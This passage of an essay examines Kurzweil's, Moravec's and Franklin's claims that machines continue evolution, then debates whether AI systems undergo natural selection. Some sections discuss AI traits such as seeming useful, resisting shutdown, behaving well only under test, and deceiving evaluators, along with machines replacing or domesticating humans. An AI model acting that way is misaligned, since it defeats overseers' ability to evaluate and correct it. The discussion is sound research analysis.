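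AI engineers largely avoided this obstacle by training neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data. This produced powerful systems without requiring engineers to understand the brain, or even the finished networks, in much detail. Kurzweil had listed training among the possible routes in 2001, though he thought copying the brain's design more compelling. So even if the complexity brake holds for neuroscience, it didn't prevent the progress in AI that Allen and Greaves thought it would delay. That progress doesn't show that p equals 1, however, because training improved along with a huge increase in spending on computers, and such an increase can produce exponential progress even when returns are diminishing.

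### The graph of milestones

Kurzweil relies on a graph called "Countdown to Singularity" to connect computing with the rest of evolution. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the number of years by ten. The events run from the origin of life through mammals, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture and printing to the personal computer, and they fall close to a straight line. About two billion years separate the origin of life from the next event, while fourteen years separate the personal computer from the World Wide Web.

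A line like this is surprisingly hard to avoid. Suppose somebody picks eight events, from 1 billion, 100 million, 10 million, 1 million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The first gap is 900 million years, the next is 90 million, then 9 million, and so on. Every gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so the points lie on a straight line whether the events are great turning points in the history of life or trivial ones.

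Real lists are less regular, but the gap between one event and the next can never exceed the first event's age, because the next event also happened in the past. On a graph that covers nine powers of ten, a point that is off by a factor of three still looks close to the line. The points would depart clearly from the line only if a list included many ancient events close together, such as a dozen turning points within the Cambrian explosion, the burst of new animal forms about 540 million years ago. People who list great events seldom do that, because they know and care more about recent times and tend to group the distant past under a few large headings.

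Myers accuses Kurzweil of lumping events together to make them fit the line. Kurzweil does plot writing and the wheel as a single point on his graph, as well as printing and the experimental method, and the telephone, electricity and radio. If he had plotted them separately, some of the gaps between events would have fallen well below the line.

Kurzweil replies that the pattern doesn't depend on his own choice of events. He plots fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and gets a thicker version of the same line. This answers the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself. But the list-makers were all looking back from roughly the same moment, so they could easily share a bias that combining their lists wouldn't remove. And two of the lists are by the same person, the physicist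 Theodore Modis, who also merged the events from different lists into 28 "canonical milestones".

Modis reached nearly the opposite conclusion from the same milestones. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to them and preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change has already peaked and will now decline. He also deduced that we are about halfway through the lifetime of the universe. Twenty-eight dates seem too few to support that claim, and Kurzweil's reading of them should be treated with the same caution. Franklin remarked that such time lines "can be bent to almost any will".

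The line on Kurzweil's graph stops about thirty years before his book came out. The journalist Kevin Drum, who agreed with him that machines would become intelligent, extended it to the present in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). The extended line implied that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The writer Kevin Kelly objected more generally that a graph of this kind always puts the singularity at "now", whenever somebody draws it. For example, an educated Roman with a list of great events would have found them speeding up towards his own time.

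Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He pointed out that a logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the future, and said that "the only point of these graphs is that there has been acceleration". He is right about the mathematics, and for forecasting he uses other graphs, with ordinary calendar years along the bottom. But this means the milestones can't help predict when anything will happen. The calculation no longer includes the continuity between life and computers, which made the forecast look like more than a trend in electronics.

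Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, takes the milestones more seriously. He finds that they fit a simple formula in which the rate of events is inversely proportional to the time remaining before about 2029. A separate series by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives about 2027. Korotayev expects the pace of change to slow after that point. The fit is less impressive because rainy afternoons recalled from memory also follow this formula almost perfectly, with the infinite rate at the present day. We should therefore expect lists made by people looking backwards to point to a date shortly after they were compiled.

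A better test would use a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which events were important. Chaisson (2014), in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society*, gives rough estimates of the energy each person uses. It doubled from about 2,000 kilocalories a day among australopithecines three million years ago to 4,000 among hunter-gatherers 300,000 years ago. It reached 12,000 with farming 10,000 years ago, and the world average is now about 55,000. Human culture therefore seems to have sped up, even if one rejects Kurzweil's list. However, the estimates go back only to our recent ancestors, and Chaisson notes that growth of this sort often levels off. He also ranks all complex systems, from stars to societies, by the energy flowing through each gram of them, and sees no evidence in these figures that the coming change is unique. He points out that a jet airliner ranks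 far above a human brain on this measure, so a higher value needn't mean more intelligence.

### Whether evolution has a direction

Kurzweil believes that evolution has a direction. In the 2001 essay he writes that it moves towards greater complexity, intelligence, beauty and love, and so towards our conception of God, though it never reaches it. He adds that this is an observation about the result and that his forecasts don't depend on it. Still, the belief explains why he treats a merger with machines as the next step for life as a whole, while others might see it only as an oddity of one species.

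The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that evolution has no drive towards complexity. He compared it to a drunkard who staggers at random between a wall and a gutter, and always ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him on the other side. Life began about as simple as it can be, so it had very little room to become simpler. Even if lineages gained and lost complexity equally often, the complexity of the most complex organism alive would tend to increase over time. Most organisms would stay simple, and bacteria are still the most common form of life, as they were three billion years ago.

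Gould's explanation can be tested against the idea of a general drive towards complexity. Such a drive should make descendants more complex than their ancestors more often than the reverse, even in lineages far above the minimum possible complexity. Gould cites the biologist Daniel McShea, who compared the backbones of ancestral and descendant mammals and found no such bias. Parasites have often become simpler. A random walk also wouldn't produce the acceleration Kurzweil describes. In the simplest version, a lineage's typical distance from the minimum grows with the square root of time, so it takes four times as long to get twice as far.

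Gould didn't deny that technology advances. He thought culture can progress partly because people combine ideas from separate traditions, whereas separate species almost never rejoin. So he could accept nearly everything Kurzweil says about computers and still reject the claim that they continue a trend in the history of life.

Gould's drunkard can always stagger back towards the wall. *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, in which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry also criticise the clay theory, describes changes that are much harder to undo. In several of them, units that once reproduced independently came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Separate genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals and plants, and solitary insects into colonies. Other transitions changed how information passes between generations, the latest being human language. Parts that have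 specialised, such as liver cells, usually can't go back to living alone. Lineages that pass a transition therefore start staggering, in effect, from a new wall further along the street.

Evolution can therefore preserve gains in complexity without being driven towards them. This explains why a few lineages have become so complex, but Maynard Smith and Szathmáry saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages in general to do so. The transitions happened because they benefited the organisms involved at the time, whatever they later made possible. They also followed no regular schedule. Cells with a nucleus took roughly two billion years to appear and, as far as anyone knows, arose only once, while many-celled bodies evolved repeatedly.

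Kurzweil could abandon the claim that evolution has a general drive altogether, since the future he predicts requires only one species that builds computers. He would then have to argue from the record of technology alone, which provides a few centuries of good data about one species, and he could no longer cite four billion years of evolution as evidence of the same trend.

### Why merger and not replacement

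The law of accelerating returns is as compatible with Moravec's robots as with a merger. Kurzweil's argument for a merger starts from the difference in how fast brains and machines improve. In *Reinventing humanity* (2006), he estimates that one brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and all human brains together about 10²⁶, and he thinks that even genetic engineering would barely change those numbers. Machines keep getting faster and can copy a skill from one to another in moments. Kurzweil concludes that people who want to keep up will have to add machinery to their brains.

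Kurzweil expects humans to merge with machines using nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell or smaller. People would swallow or inject billions of these robots, which would travel through the capillaries of the brain, exchange signals with nearby neurons, and communicate by radio with one another and with outside computers. A person could then form new connections between distant neurons or add artificial ones, and could order the nanobots to leave if the experiment went badly. Kurzweil sees this as a continuation of our habit of relying on devices. In an interview with Big Think, he places us late in the fourth epoch and says a device he carries might as well be inside him, since he wouldn't lose it there.

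*The Singularity Is Nearer* keeps most of this scheme. Krohn (2025), in *The Six Epochs of Intelligence Evolution*, finds the same six epochs in it, each depending on the one before. Kurzweil still expects that by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and multiply their intelligence a millionfold. The main change is the source of the intelligence. In 2005 he expected to get much of the software by reverse-engineering the brain, but by 2024 he could point to neural networks that had learned from data. This makes a merger somewhat harder to argue for, because a machine modelled closely on the brain might be easy to connect to one, whereas a language model has no particular part that corresponds to the hippocampus.

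Exponential growth also creates a problem after the merger. Suppose the machine half of a person's mind doubles in power every year while the biological half stays the same. Ten years after the two are equal, neurons do about a thousandth of the thinking. By Kurzweil's figures, signals travel at least three million times as fast in machines as in brains. If every thought still has to pass through the neurons, they slow the whole system down, and a rival without neurons would outperform it. If most thoughts bypass them, the original brain contributes little. Whether the person has survived is a separate question, which Kurzweil himself finds hard.

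He partly avoids the difficulty by stretching the word "human". He writes that machine intelligence "should still be considered human" because it comes entirely from a civilisation of humans and machines. But Moravec's robots come from the same civilisation. If origin is enough to make a mind human, then humanity survives even if robots replace every person, and the word "merger" no longer distinguishes Kurzweil's future from Moravec's. The philosopher Max More distinguished merger from replacement in his dialogue with Kurzweil. He described Moravec's version as one in which "humans have no guaranteed place", and thought that a gradual joining of people and computers was more likely but would take hard work and some luck.

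In 2001, Kurzweil expected both enhanced people and wholly artificial minds, as well as some people who would decline to be enhanced. He suggested that the superhuman intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" to those who declined, although looking after these people would take "only a trivial portion" of the available intellect. This is close to Moravec's retirement on Earth, though Kurzweil describes the machines' role more cheerfully.

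Maynard Smith and Szathmáry count one biological merger as part of a major transition. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium began living inside another cell, and its descendants became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Neither partner replaced the other, but the bacterium's descendants lost most of their genes or transferred them to the host. Human mitochondria now have 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Kurzweil assumes that humans would be the host in a merger with machines, but by his own estimates of computing power, we would be in the bacterium's position.

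## Franklin on degrees of mind and the domestication of humans

Moravec and Kurzweil both judge machines by how close they come to the human brain, while Franklin starts with the simplest things that sense and act. In *Artificial Minds*, Franklin (1995) argues that a mind is the control structure of an autonomous agent, meaning whatever in the agent determines what it does next. He thinks mind comes in degrees, so he sees little point in asking whether a thing has one.

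### Mind as whatever chooses the next action

Franklin (1997) reduced this view to seven tenets in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, two years after the book. The first is that "the overriding task of mind is to produce the next action". Actions serve drives that evolution or a designer has built in. Minds turn sensations into information for their own use and re-create memories to help them act. They tend to consist of fairly independent modules that communicate little, and to rely on many unrelated mechanisms. The last tenet is that minds come in many types, with vastly different abilities.

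Reasoning and memory matter to Franklin because they help an agent decide what to do. Paine explains the evolutionary basis for this view in the review *We have the technology* (Times Higher Education, 1996). Real minds evolved to keep organisms alive in complicated surroundings, so anyone who models memory or planning on its own risks missing its purpose.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, proposed a formal definition of an autonomous agent to distinguish software agents from ordinary programs. Under this definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of "its own agenda", and its actions affect what it senses later. A hammer isn't an agent, because the carpenter using it is the one acting. A payroll program isn't an agent either, because it stops after printing the cheques, and the cheques normally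 don't affect what it reads next.

Four examples show how much the definition lets in.

| Agent | What it senses | What it does | Source of its drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Temperature | Turns the heating on and off | A designer |
| Bacterium | Chemicals in the water | Swims straight or tumbles | Natural selection |
| Can-collecting robot | Obstacles, cans, its own wheels | Wanders, reaches, grips | Designers |
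| Sand wasp | Landmarks, prey, the state of her burrow | Digs, hunts, stocks the burrow | Natural selection |

Franklin credits a thermostat with a single drive, to keep the one number that makes up its environment within a range. The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* does slightly more. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles, and swims off in a random new direction. Chemical changes in its receptors preserve a trace of the last few seconds, and it tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising. It therefore drifts towards food without representing where the food is.

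Researchers at MIT built the robot, Herbert, in the 1980s to wander around their offices picking up empty drink cans. It had no central plan. When the wheels stopped turning, the arm began to search for a can, and when something broke a beam of light between the fingers, the hand closed. Each module responded to changes the others had made in the world, so they hardly needed to communicate. Franklin recommends this kind of design because checking the environment often usually takes less work than building a model of it.

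A female sand wasp digs a burrow, flies off to hunt, paralyses her prey, finds her way back and leaves the prey for her young to eat. Cognitive scientists often cite a related digger wasp, *Sphex*, to show that insects are automata. In the story, she leaves a paralysed cricket at the entrance while she inspects the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a short way, she drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and she will repeat this endlessly. In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) traced the observation to the French naturalist Henri Fabre in 1879 and found the evidence much less clear than the anecdote. Fabre himself saw some wasps drag the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. The wasp is therefore probably less like a thermostat than the story suggests.

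Organisms and machines alternate in this series. Only the table's last column separates them, and that column doesn't matter under Franklin's definition, because a drive counts whether it came from evolution or from an engineer. An artificial mind is therefore another case of something that already ranges from bacteria to people.

The continuity in Franklin's scale of minds is weaker than the kind Moravec and Kurzweil need, because the scale only compares abilities. One could similarly arrange mammals by weight, from shrew to whale, in a smooth series without learning which descended from which. Franklin's scale gives a reason to doubt that there is a barrier between natural and artificial minds, but no reason to think that one process produced both or that the process has a direction.

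### How far the word "mind" can stretch

Most people would hesitate to say that a thermostat has a mind, because they expect a mind to involve experience, or at least beliefs that can turn out to be wrong. Franklin answers this in his last tenet by describing how mind is "most usefully thought of". He is proposing a way to use the word, which should be judged by what it helps people understand.

Attributing a mind to wasps and robots helps quite a lot, because asking what drives them and how they choose between actions leads to discoveries about how they work. It helps very little with a thermostat, because an engineer who knows how the switch works learns nothing from hearing that the thermostat has a mind. The same is true of a toilet cistern, which meets the definition equally well because it senses the water level through a float and refills itself.

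The definition also makes it easy to show that artificial minds exist. In the early seventeenth century, the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel built a furnace that regulated its own temperature, and by Franklin's standard people have been making minds ever since. Readers may infer from the book's claim that machines can have minds that they can also understand or suffer, but the definition supports neither conclusion.

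Baxter (2009) wrote on his blog that Franklin and Graesser's definition could serve as a basic guide for discussion, but that their categories of agents were arbitrary. He also noted that the definition assumes autonomy. The phrase "its own agenda" is difficult to apply to a thermostat, because a homeowner chooses the temperature and it isn't obvious why the agenda belongs to the device. Franklin replies that the drive is simply a causal mechanism inside the device. That is clear enough, but it makes "own" mean little more than "located inside".

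Recent AI systems raise the same problem. A language model that answers one question and stops is much like the payroll program. If a developer lets the same model run commands, read the error messages and try again, it senses the results of its own actions over time and meets most of the definition. But it is unclear, as with the thermostat, whether the model then has its own agenda or only the user's.

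But if mind is all or nothing, as Franklin's critics hold, then at some point in evolution a creature with a mind had parents without one. Such a sharp break is hard to believe, and treating mind as a matter of degree avoids it. Gradual changes can still add up to a large difference, and Franklin allowed for this by reserving "cognitive agent" for agents capable of most of what human thinking involves, such as planning, forming concepts, learning and creativity. In 1997 he thought that only humans, and perhaps some higher animals, seemed to qualify.

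Franklin's talk of more and less mind also suggests a single scale, which fits badly with his last tenet. A wasp can find her burrow again after a long flight but can't add, while a pocket calculator adds perfectly but isn't an agent. If one ability can exist without another, a machine could far exceed people in some abilities and remain well behind in others, so there may be no single answer to when it will overtake us.

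### Stubbs's great leaps

Franklin discusses one scheme that puts machines into the history of life. Derek Stubbs, who wrote about neural networks, divides that history into seven "great leaps" of adaptation. He counts the sixth as artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units.

Stubbs had a good reason to single them out, because a neural network changes its own behaviour in response to examples, as a nervous system does. Earlier machines mostly did what their designers had specified, and somebody had to redesign them if circumstances changed.

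Franklin relays the scheme with some reserve, which fits his view that time lines can be arranged to suit almost anyone. Stubbs's list makes neural networks look like the next item in a series because he chose adaptation as his theme. A historian of energy could put the steam engine in the same place, and a historian of communication the telegraph.

Stubbs's leap also differs from Franklin's artificial mind. A neural network that reads handwritten postcodes has adapted to its task, but it isn't an autonomous agent, because its answers don't affect which envelope comes next. A thermostat is an agent but never adapts. In machines, the abilities to adapt and to act can develop separately, and engineers then have to combine them. This is easy to overlook because people, wasps and even bacteria do both.

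### Three doubts about Moravec's dates

In *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion calculations per second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by about 2030. Franklin respected the argument but had three doubts about this timetable.

He pointed out that predictions often fail. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but none beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Forecasts can also be too cautious. In 2015 many Go players thought a computer was still a decade or so from beating the best of them, but one did so the following year. A poor record of prediction is therefore a reason to allow for a wider range of dates, both earlier and later than Moravec's, but doesn't by itself make a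 later date more likely.

His second doubt was that growth curves level off, which is hard to detect in advance. In the standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached, so something at 1 percent of its ceiling still grows at 99 percent of its original rate. Going from 1 percent to 10 percent takes only about 4 percent longer than it would with no ceiling. Moravec could have had decades of excellent data on computing power and still not have known whether a limit was near. Kurzweil's reply is that a new method will take over, but this doesn't establish where the final limit lies.

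The third doubt was that enough computing power doesn't supply the program. This follows from Franklin's view of mind, because if a mind is a collection of many unrelated mechanisms, a faster computer only runs them faster, and somebody still has to find each one and fit it to the rest. He knew this was slow work. In the 1997 paper he describes Virtual Mattie, a program from his own group that corresponded by email with seminar organisers and sent out announcements. Even this required combining and extending two existing designs, one for choosing actions and another for perception.

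Franklin also advised designers to build in as much knowledge as possible, because learning everything would take too much computing even in simple cases. With that approach, writing the program is a separate problem from building the hardware. The two are more closely linked if a system can learn most of what it needs, because more computing power then allows more learning. AI developers later broadly took this second approach.

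Franklin did not question the outcome, although his second and third doubts could have led him to. Machines would never catch up if computing power levelled off far below what a mind needs, or if nobody found the program.

Franklin could reasonably answer that brains prove that both obstacles can be overcome. A brain is a physical object that uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, so no law of physics rules out that much ability in that little space. Evolution also produced the brain's program without any understanding of it. Human-level machines are therefore possible, though this doesn't show that people will build them. His view that mind comes in degrees adds less to the argument than it seems to, because something that comes in degrees can still have an upper limit, as speed does.

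### The bush robot

In *Mind Children*, Moravec also imagines what a superintelligent machine might look like. His "bush robot" has a stem that branches repeatedly into thinner limbs, ending in about a trillion tiny fingers. It could take apart and rebuild almost anything, and Moravec suggests it could watch a film by running its fingers along the moving strip.

Franklin uses the bush robot to show how much a mind depends on its body. If a mind's task is to choose the next action, the actions its body can perform determine the problem it has to solve. A mind that controlled a trillion fingers, rather than a person's two hands, would have to be organised very differently. It would probably have to leave most decisions to the limbs, because no central part could attend to them all.

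Its view of the world would differ as well. Franklin holds that agents divide the world into objects according to their own senses and needs, in ways that are partly inherited or designed and partly learned. We see a chair as one thing because we sit on it and move it as a whole. A creature that handled every fibre of the upholstery separately might have little use for the category "chair".

A robot built like this would have even less use than other machines for the parts of our culture that depend on having a human body. It might still understand them, because a machine can learn from human writing. Language models have learned many human categories, including chairs, without having bodies that can sit.

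Franklin thinks a mind can be embodied without flesh, or even a physical body in the usual sense. One of his software agents, Sumpy, "lives" in a computer's file system, where it wanders between directories, compresses and backs up files, and sleeps when the machine is busy. He counts it as embodied because its senses and actions fit its surroundings. The minds in his series could therefore become very unlike ours while still doing the same basic job, and people living alongside them might find them hard to understand.

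### Humans as livestock

Franklin takes his closing thought about our future from *Microcosmos* (1986), by the biologist Lynn Margulis and her son Dorion Sagan. Margulis had done much to persuade biologists that mitochondria began as bacteria. She and Sagan suggest that humans may survive as support systems for machines. They compare us to the bacteria that became chloroplasts, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight. Those bacteria have flourished far more inside plants than their free-living relatives have outside.

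Franklin suggests that humans might multiply under the care of machines as cattle and sheep have under ours. Butler made a similar prediction in 1863, but his was about how well the machines would treat us, not how many of us there would be.

If success means leaving many copies of one's genes, domestication has been very successful for cattle. There are roughly one and a half billion cattle and more than a billion sheep in the world, while the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in Poland in 1627.

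But no cow is better off because there are a billion others. A large herd benefits the farmer, and it benefits the genes in the sense that more copies of them exist, but the number of cattle doesn't show whether their lives are good or bad. Farmers commonly take a dairy calf from its mother within a day or two of birth, and usually send beef cattle to slaughter before they are three, although cattle can live for twenty years.

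Human history shows the same gap. Farming let the human population grow from a few million to many times that number, but many people probably lived worse than before. Skeletons from some early farming communities are shorter and show more signs of disease than those of the hunter-gatherers who came before them.

The advantage of large numbers lasts only while the keeper has a use for the animals. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules around 1920. By 1960, after tractors and trucks had taken over their work, it had about 3 million. Humans could thrive as a support system only if the machines kept needing support. If Moravec is right about robots, they would have no practical reason to keep billions of people. They might keep some out of affection or curiosity, as people keep horses now, but a population of pets or exhibits could be very small.

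Domestication would also change people. Farmers have bred from the animals that were easiest to manage, and domestic sheep have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives. In Franklin's terms, a domesticated human would still be an autonomous agent, with a mind that chose the next action in the service of its drives, but the machines would have helped select those drives. After enough generations, people might sincerely say they were content, but this would be poor evidence that the arrangement was good for them, since the machines could have bred them to feel that way.

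## Whether machines evolve by natural selection

Franklin imagined machines keeping people as livestock, and such machines could breed us for tameness. Whether selection is also shaping the machines depends partly on what "evolve" means. Writers on this subject use the word in at least three senses.

The loosest sense of "evolution" is change over time, as when astronomers describe the evolution of a star. Cultural descent with modification is a narrower sense, in which people make new things by copying and altering old ones. Natural selection also requires some variants to leave more successors than others, and the population to change as a result. A clockmaker who builds one clock a year, each an improved copy of the last, produces descent with modification but not natural selection, because the designs never compete.

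Kurzweil's argument depends mostly on cultural descent. His law of accelerating returns requires each generation of tools to help make the next, which could happen with a single company and no competition. His definition of evolution as the creation of increasing order requires only change over time. Moravec relies on cultural descent for his claim that culture is moving into machines. He also relies on natural selection, because he expects it to determine which of the orphaned companies in space survive. Franklin's scale of minds doesn't depend on any of the three senses of evolution, although he assumes in his remark about livestock that machines would select among people.

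The computer scientist Adleman (2024), in *Darwin Turing Dawkins*, tries to cover genes, ideas and computer files with one theory. He treats them all as units of information and measures their success by how many physical objects store a copy. The smallpox genome, for example, once existed only in viruses, but since the early 1990s it has also existed in computers, from which a laboratory might one day rebuild the virus. The theory describes well how information moves to a new carrier, as in Moravec's takeover. But a large number of copies doesn't show that natural selection produced them. Researchers copied the smallpox genome because they wanted to study it, and it didn't have to outcompete a rival version.

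### Lewontin's conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the fullest argument that AI systems will meet them. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, states them as follows:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Retention: later versions of individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
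3. Differential fitness: different variants propagate at different rates.

Hendrycks expects variation because an army, a company and a household will each want an AI adapted to its own needs. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) disputes this, arguing that many AI models are monolithic and can't generate heritable variation. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden (2025) likens training a neural network to one round of selection. The network starts with random connection strengths, and training strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest, but nothing then adds new variation to what survived.

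Both criticisms apply to what happens inside one model, whereas Lewontin's condition is about variation among the members of a population. Developers supply that variation by training rival models and adapting them to different jobs, and some systems now produce variation themselves. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose agents rewrite their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations.

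Retention looks easy for software, which anyone can copy exactly. Hendrycks also counts imitation as retention, along with the reuse of data and designs when developers train a new model from scratch. In his example, Microsoft replaced its Internet Explorer browser with Edge, which it built on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even through a competitor.

However, Harris (2026) points out in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that AI systems that design their own successors could have little in common with their descendants after one generation. Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, models this as a branching tree of programs. Each program proposes successors, and humans decide how much computing power to give them, which determines the program's fitness. Average fitness needn't rise in this model, and could even fall towards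 zero, for instance if every program in a single line designed a slightly worse one. To prove that fitness would climb to the highest reachable level, Harris had to assume that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has some minimum chance of founding a line of exact copies of itself.

Differential fitness is the least controversial condition, since some AI systems spread more than others. Hendrycks lists traits that could help them spread, including being useful, merely seeming useful, and being hard to switch off. A company is more likely to keep running an AI it has built into its daily operations than one it can easily do without, whether or not anyone planned that outcome.

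AI systems therefore seem to meet Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that these conditions are minimal and that a population can meet them to varying degrees. Most computer viruses, for example, reproduce at different rates but have no source of new variation. Showing that selection occurs doesn't establish how much of the change in AI it explains.

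### A worked example

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, separates the change that selection causes from everything else. Let z be an agent's score on some trait, w the number of successors it leaves, and z′ the average score of those successors. A bar marks an average over the population, and E means the average of the expression in brackets. The change in the average score from one generation to the next is

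Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w(z′ − z)]/w̄

The selection term, on the left, is positive when agents with higher scores leave more successors. Cov stands for covariance, the average of w times z minus the product of their averages. The transmission term, on the right, measures how much successors differ from the agents they came from.

Suppose the trait is how readily an agent bends its instructions to get a job done. Of 100 agents, 60 are cautious, score 0.2 and leave one successor each. The other 40 are bold, score 0.6 and leave three each. The average score is 0.36 and the average number of successors is 1.8. The average product of the two is 0.84, so the covariance is 0.84 − (1.8 × 0.36) = 0.192. Dividing it by 1.8 gives a selection term of about 0.107.

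| What developers do | Selection | Transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every agent faithfully | +0.107 | 0 | 0.467 |
| Retrain the bold agents' successors to 0.3 | +0.107 | −0.200 | 0.267 |

Selection is equally strong in both cases, because 40 percent of the agents produce two-thirds of the next generation. But the average falls when developers retrain the bold agents' successors. Retraining them to 0.5 wouldn't have been enough to lower the average, which still rises if they score above 0.44. Deliberate design can therefore outweigh real selection, depending on the size of each effect.

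The example shows that Hendrycks isn't quite right to say that, since AI will meet the basic conditions, what remains is "only a question of evolutionary pressure's intensity". The bold agents may leave any number of successors, but the average can't exceed 0.3 if developers retrain them all. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of the conditions, which requires that variation be retained "without developmental bias". Retraining is a bias of this kind, so the stricter conditions fail here even though the basic ones hold.

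### Designers and dog breeders

Boudry and Friederich think foresight is the most important difference between AI and Darwinian evolution. Engineers partly understand what they are building, so they can make large, well-aimed changes and reject bad ones before trying them. Hendrycks thinks natural selection still applies to AI because developers choose under competitive pressure, so they mostly choose what keeps them competitive, even if they would prefer something else.

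Boudry and Friederich accept that deliberate breeding meets Lewontin's conditions, but accuse Hendrycks of relying on two definitions of natural selection. They say he uses the broad one, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI, and then predicts selfish machines, which would follow only if the selection were blind. Their counterexample is dogs, which vary, inherit their traits and reproduce at different rates. Breeders have favoured meekness and obedience in many breeds, and have killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing, and the result is close to the opposite of selfishness. Breeders can also produce aggressive dogs, so the outcome depends on what the breeder wants.

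The comparison refutes the idea that selection always produces selfishness, but it is less reassuring about AI, because breeders can select only for what they can observe. As Darwin wrote, "Man can act only on external and visible characters". In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call it a "breeder" scenario when humans control which AI systems reproduce. They warn in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that even these scenarios can go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

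An AI might also behave well only when it recognises a test, which dogs aren't known to do. Boudry and Friederich answer that a machine would have to be selfish already to hide selfish motives, so deception can't explain how selfishness began. This is a fair reply to stories about scheming machines, but Harris describes how deception could evolve without any motives. If an AI gets more computing power by misleading human evaluators, in addition to what it gets for its real ability, evolution will select for both ability and deception. The first deceptive variant could arise by accident, as the first floppy-eared dog presumably did. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of human judgment, which would be easier for an AI that writes proofs than for one that gives advice.

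Boudry and Friederich also expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence grows, since superintelligent machines would plan their own improvement. Moravec doubted that even a superintelligence could foresee enough to do this. Competition also continues when all the competitors plan, as it does between rival companies, some of which still go bankrupt.

### Acquired traits and borrowed ideas

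Another objection is that machines pass on what they have learned. An animal that learns a trick doesn't give its offspring genes for it, but an AI's successor can start with everything the AI learned. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life Lamarckian, after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

Lo and Zhao compare it with ordinary Darwinian evolution in a simple model. Each individual takes one of two actions, and those that choose the wrong one leave no offspring. If one action succeeds 80 percent of the time, a lineage does best in the long run when 80 percent of its members take it. A lineage that always took that action would die out the first time the action failed. One that split evenly would grow about 18 percent less per generation than the best lineage.

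If behaviour is fixed at birth, a badly adapted population adapts only as its better lineages spread, which can take arbitrarily long if they start out rare. Individuals that learn and pass on their learning don't have to wait for this. Lo and Zhao prove that, when learning is effective enough, populations that learn this way adapt faster than those with fixed behaviour, and faster still if individuals can generate several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. Inheriting acquired traits therefore speeds up adaptation without stopping selection. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

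However, the more learning contributes, the less of the improvement is due to selection. If every successor learned to score 0.1 higher than its predecessor, the average would rise by 0.1 even if all the agents left equal numbers of successors. Directed search can also follow a faulty measure of success. When Lo and Zhao gave their agents such a measure, more searching led them to the wrong behaviour faster, while their measured performance kept improving. Natural selection doesn't rely on a separate measure of success, because it acts on which individuals leave offspring. In the model, it can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

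The model supports Moravec's view that learning and planning make evolution faster, but not his view that they leave its nature much the same. With learning and planning, evolution can move toward the wrong target while appearing to improve, which can't happen under natural selection alone.

Ideas also spread between machine lineages, whereas most animals inherit only from their parents. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when everyone shares improvements. Suppose developers with cautious agents notice how well the bold ones are doing and give their agents' successors a score of 0.6. The average then rises from 0.36 to 0.6, with borrowing contributing 0.133 of the increase and selection 0.107.

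Bacteria offer a partial answer because they pick up genes from unrelated neighbours, yet natural selection still spreads antibiotic resistance among them. An article about the *Evolvable AI* paper on the South African site Stuff describes a possible machine equivalent, in which a language model works out what function it needs to survive, then finds the code and adds it to itself. Such borrowing would produce variation for selection to act on.

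In such cases, selection may act on the borrowed idea more than on the machine that uses it. Lo and Zhao give an example of a search that resembles evolution. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents working together had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to the company, the agents tried different approaches, shared findings and built on the promising ones. They took about 88 hours to reach the solution and another 17 to put it into a form that a computer could check and to verify it. The ideas varied, spread and died out, but the agents didn't need to have descendants. Ideas that spread this way have no single line of parents, which makes it hard to draw a family tree of machines.

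### Buyers and escaped machines

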